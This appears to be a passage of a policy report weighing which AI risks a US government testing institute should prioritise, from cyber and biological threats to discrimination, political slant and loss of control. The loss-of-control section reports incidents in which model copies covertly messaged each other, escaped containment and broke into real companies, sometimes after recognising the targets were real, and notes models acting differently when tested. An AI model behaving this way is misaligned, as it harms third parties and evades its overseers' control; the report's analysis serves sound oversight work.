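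The practical answer is for institutes in friendly countries to agree on one set of hacking, biological and chemical tests, run them once on an identified version of the model, and accept each other's scores. Each government would add tests for its own languages and legal requirements, as well as its own secret tests. Private groups are already building part of this. For example, the non-profit MLCommons, with Microsoft's support, is working with institutions in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to extend a shared safety benchmark to more languages and cultures. Governments would accept each other's scores more readily if the network first ran a proper comparison between laboratories, starting with an open-weight model that every member can download.

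## Which risks should be tested first

Governments can share tests only for the risks they all want to test, but there is no agreement on which risks to test, even within the United States. CAISI has about 30 staff, so testing one risk leaves it less time to test others.

### The case for security first

In June 2025, Howard Lutnick reasoned that government had overreached. He promised in the Commerce Department statement that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", while AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". On this view, the government should test for a few grave dangers and otherwise leave developers alone.

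Brookings, a Washington think tank, gives a better argument for the same priority. A model that can help a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that is unusually good at hacking, carries that ability into every product built on it, so someone has to manage the risk at the model level. Government testers also have classified knowledge that this work needs.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, accepts that the cyber risk is serious but doubts that the government can handle it. Its *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) is about Executive Order 14409, not Lutnick's statement of a year earlier. It points out that the administration had cut a third of the staff at CISA, one of the agencies setting up the classified test, and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. It warns that "testing and threat sharing alone will not head off a cybersecurity catastrophe".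 This is a strong criticism of how the administration has pursued its priority, but not a reason to put another risk first, since any testing programme needs experienced staff.

The more basic objection is that security is too narrow a goal. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), written when Britain renamed its institute, explains that safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. Testers who look only for what an attacker could do may miss harm that a model causes in ordinary use or by acting on its own.

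### Is a cyber threshold enough?

Executive Order 14409 is narrower still, basing its threshold for a covered frontier model on "advanced cyber capabilities" alone (Federal Register, 2026). There are good reasons to start with cyber capabilities, since hacking tests are easy to score and models had already broken into real companies by the summer of 2026. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) called the focus understandable but had a reservation about future models.

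A model can be dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking, so a threshold based on hacking skill could miss it. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on one science benchmark, 74% to 72%, but solved 32% of the hacking challenges against 46% for Opus. A threshold of 40% on that hacking test would have covered Opus and missed V4 Pro. Neither score measures the ability to make a weapon. The review also reportedly exempts open-weight models like V4 Pro, but the same pattern could occur in a closed American model.

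A specialised model trained mainly on genetic sequences might help to design a pathogen without being able to write working code for a cyberattack. President Biden's 2023 order allowed for this by setting the reporting threshold for such models at a thousandth of the computing power it used for others. A developer could also train a general model to be poor at hacking while leaving its knowledge of biology intact.

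CAISI still tests for biological and chemical risks under its agreements, but with far fewer resources. The unpublished framework may be broader than the order, because it reportedly refers to "national security risks" in general. The Congressional Research Service warned that narrow criteria for covered models could leave gaps, and the most worrying gap is in biology.

Adding a biological threshold would be sensible, but hacking and biological risks call for different reviews. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay by a forecaster of AI development, suggests that defenders are probably at a greater disadvantage in biology than in hacking, and that refusals can reduce biological risk with less harm to defenders. A bank that gets a hacking model early can repair its software, but a hospital that gets a biology model 30 days early can't do much to protect its patients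 from a new pathogen. For biology, the government should therefore use the time before release mainly to test whether the safeguards hold.

### Discrimination, privacy and effects on users

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Executive Order Tracker* (2026) acknowledges that better cyber defence would help Black communities along with everyone else, but it objects that Executive Order 14409 does not mention civil rights or discrimination by algorithms.

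The foundation's best evidence is a 2019 study of face recognition, in which NIST found that many algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were African American or Asian than when they were white. An algorithm that makes this mistake once in 10,000 comparisons of white faces would make it between once in 1,000 and once in 100 for the other groups. NIST warned that the consequences could include false accusations. These risks are demonstrable in the ordinary sense of the word, and NIST measured them without classified information.

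But unlike face recognition, which performs one task and so has an error rate, a general-purpose model has no single rate of discrimination, because the result depends largely on what an employer or lender asks it to do and which records it is given. It therefore makes sense for agencies that know hiring or lending to test the finished systems used in those fields. Britain's technology secretary made a similar choice when he left bias to other parts of his department.

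The case for leaving AI discrimination to other agencies is weaker in the United States. According to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Department of Labor have withdrawn their guidance on it, so there may be nobody testing for it. In December 2025, Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require testing of algorithms before and after they go into use.

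Some effects on users, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, develop over months. Researchers would need to follow real users after release to detect these effects.

### Political slant and foreign influence

Lutnick also wanted CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. The best argument for testing for this influence is that users can't easily detect it. Someone who asks a chatbot about Taiwan sees one answer, and only a tester who asks hundreds of questions in several languages can tell whether the answers consistently favour a government.

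Finding a neutral standard to test against is harder. In July 2025, the administration released its AI Action Plan and an order on "woke" AI in government purchasing. The same day, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference (2025), a civil rights coalition, replied that "there is no such thing as woke AI" and distinguished between AI that discriminates and AI that works for real people. The administration would presumably say that it also wants AI that works for real people. A test can show how often a model takes a position, but officials still have to decide which positions count as slanted.

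CAISI's work would be easier to defend if it separated three questions that the phrase "foreign influence" covers. Whether a model contains a backdoor and whether it denies a well-documented event are technical questions. Whether it gives a fair account of a disputed policy is a political judgement, and if a government agency graded American models on it, people would have good reason to distrust the agency's other results. This problem is more serious than the objections to CAISI's tests of Chinese models, because Chinese developers don't depend on the agency's goodwill.

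### Loss of control and the incidents of July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, officials could set aside the risk that AI systems would escape human control because nobody had demonstrated it outside a laboratory. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* had already questioned relying on tests to rule out this risk, since developers do most of the testing themselves with little outside validation, and models may behave differently when they are being tested.

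OpenAI's incident began while the company was training several research models in May and June, none of which it intended to release. Many copies of a model worked at once, each supposedly alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some copies found ways to leave each other messages on an internal server and to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed signs of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage on the server in early July did not know how significant it was. Staff rebuilt the server and restarted the company's hacking tests, and the copies soon set up another message board.

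Copies that were stuck on test questions began to look for the answers elsewhere. From 10 July, they used exposed login details and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Some copies recognised that this was wrong and refused to take part. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

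Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs into three incidents, the earliest from April. All three involved the test environment of an outside company, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding, the environment was connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

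- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data. It carried on after recognising that the system was real.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It considered whether the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

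*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers considered the OpenAI incident the first real-world case of loss of control. Anthropic initially described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

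Human mistakes also mattered at OpenAI. The company had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests, and it estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The models' behaviour still matters even with better containment, because if a model attacks whenever someone leaves a connection open, its developer has to avoid that mistake every time.

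### Why a test before release could miss this

The main model in the OpenAI incident had no release date, so the government's 30-day review would have had no date to count back from. GPT-5.6 Sol, which reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data to a public page, had already gone to trusted partners on 26 June. If the review had existed by then, it would have run from 27 May to 26 June and ended two weeks before the break-in.

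A review during that period might have shown that Sol was good at hacking, which could have persuaded OpenAI to strengthen its containment. It would have been less likely to reveal what many copies of a different model would do together on OpenAI's own servers, where the company's monitoring was incomplete.

Rare behaviour is also hard to catch in a short test. At a rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, a tester would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once. But the rate depends heavily on the conditions. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in about a fifth of its runs in the British institute's July test, where it had open internet access. A tester would therefore learn more by recreating the conditions in which containment fails than by repeating a well-contained test.

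The right time to test depends on the risk. Criminals can misuse a closed model only once they have access to it, so testing before release is early enough unless someone steals the model first. Loss of control can happen as soon as the developer gives a model tools and a task. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued for attention to the whole of development, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that companies would use the most advanced systems internally first. The Brennan Center's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, October 2026) also called for safeguards on risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as on public releases.

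*Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and argues that delaying a model's public release can increase the danger. During the delay, the company can use the model to help build a more capable one, which may inherit its faults, and outsiders have less chance to notice problems or prepare. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos internally on 24 February and had not released it to the public four months later. The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Its argument is much stronger against long delays than against testing, which can take as little as a few days.

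In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien propose that the White House clarify that the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 applies when a company starts using a model internally. This seems a modest and natural extension, since the order already lets developers ask about unfinished models. But OpenAI did not recognise what its research model was doing until after the break-in, and a company can't volunteer information it doesn't have. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wants mandatory incident reports and the power to investigate serious cases. Those measures would help the government learn from incidents, though earlier access to models might help prevent them.

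### Measurement before verdicts

Some people would put better test methods ahead of any particular risk. Laurie Locascio's emphasis on "measurement science" and the Institute for Security and Technology's doubts about evaluations that do not yet exist both suggest this view.

The OpenAI incident unexpectedly supports this position. The hacking test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. OpenAI acknowledged that some may have no known solution. A model that solves 539 tasks scores 60% on the whole test, but if all 198 are impossible, it has solved 77% of the remaining 700. The model would fall below a government threshold of 70% on the first figure and above it on the second.

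Bad tasks were also dangerous, because models that could not find a legitimate answer kept trying riskier methods. Of the tasks that the models discussed on their message board, 93% were among the 198 that went unsolved. Checking that each task has a solution is routine work for a measurement laboratory, and here it might have prevented much of the trouble.

Agencies should not wait for mature methods before reaching any verdict, because even a crude test can show that a model is dangerous. Better methods matter most when an agency wants to declare a model safe.

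### What each priority requires from an agreement

The table shows what testers would reasonably need to test for each risk, inferred from how the tests work rather than taken from a published agreement.

| Risk | Models to cover | Safeguards during tests | Clearance | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The best at hacking, before release | Off for ability, on for protection | Some testers | Scores and conditions, with attack methods held back until repair |
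| Biological and chemical weapons | General models and small specialised ones | Off for ability, on for protection | Testers who use secret weapons data | The overall finding and few details |
| Discrimination, privacy and effects on users | Widely used models, including older ones | On, as users have them | None | Nearly everything except personal data |
| Loss of control | Internal models, from their first use with tools | Both, along with the company's own monitoring | Few testers | Accounts of incidents, after repairs |
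| Political slant and foreign influence | Popular models, including foreign ones | On, plus downloaded parameters where available | Only for some work on backdoors | Questions, answers and marking rules |

Testing for loss of control first would change the agreements most. The 2024 agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after "their public release", which doesn't clearly cover research models that a company never releases. NIST has since reported testing some models that remain unreleased, so CAISI may have broader access than that wording suggests. But to investigate an incident like the one at OpenAI, CAISI would also need records of what models do inside the company, which developers guard closely.

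After the summer's incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the model off the internet by default, check that tasks are solvable, state clearly what the model may attack, and monitor each run as it happens. The request presumably covers government agencies. These practices are sensible, but they mean that a developer is helping to set the conditions under which the government tests its product.

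A focus on security also reduces what the public can learn. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that classification could let the government widen or narrow its review without public notice. An agency testing for discrimination would have much less reason to keep its criteria secret. A programme that put measurement first would need developers to let several laboratories repeat a test on the same version of a model, and to keep that version available.

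### Disagreements about facts and about values

Researchers could settle several of these disputes. They could measure how closely hacking and biological skills correlate across many models, which would show how much a cyber-only threshold misses. They could also check whether results from a short test predict what models do during months of internal use, and whether tests of a general model predict discrimination in the hiring tools built on it.

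Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Suppose one danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and another wrongly deprives 100,000 people of a job or a loan every year. The first amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, but a government would still have to decide how to weigh those deaths against the lost jobs and loans. People also disagree about whether the state should judge a model's political views at all, and about how much secrecy to accept in return for safety.

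Lutnick's word "demonstrable" covers both a question of fact, whether someone has demonstrated a risk, and a choice about how much proof to require before spending money on it. It may be reasonable to wait for clear proof of a harm that a government can reverse. But with an engineered pathogen or an AI system that its developer can't shut down, waiting could do far more harm than an unnecessary test.

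CAISI should test cyber, biological and chemical risks first, mainly because private testers can't match the government's classified knowledge. It should treat loss of control as part of the same work, since the models in the July incidents used hacking skills that CAISI already tests. NIST, which was measuring discrimination years before CAISI existed, should test for it in a separate public programme outside CAISI.
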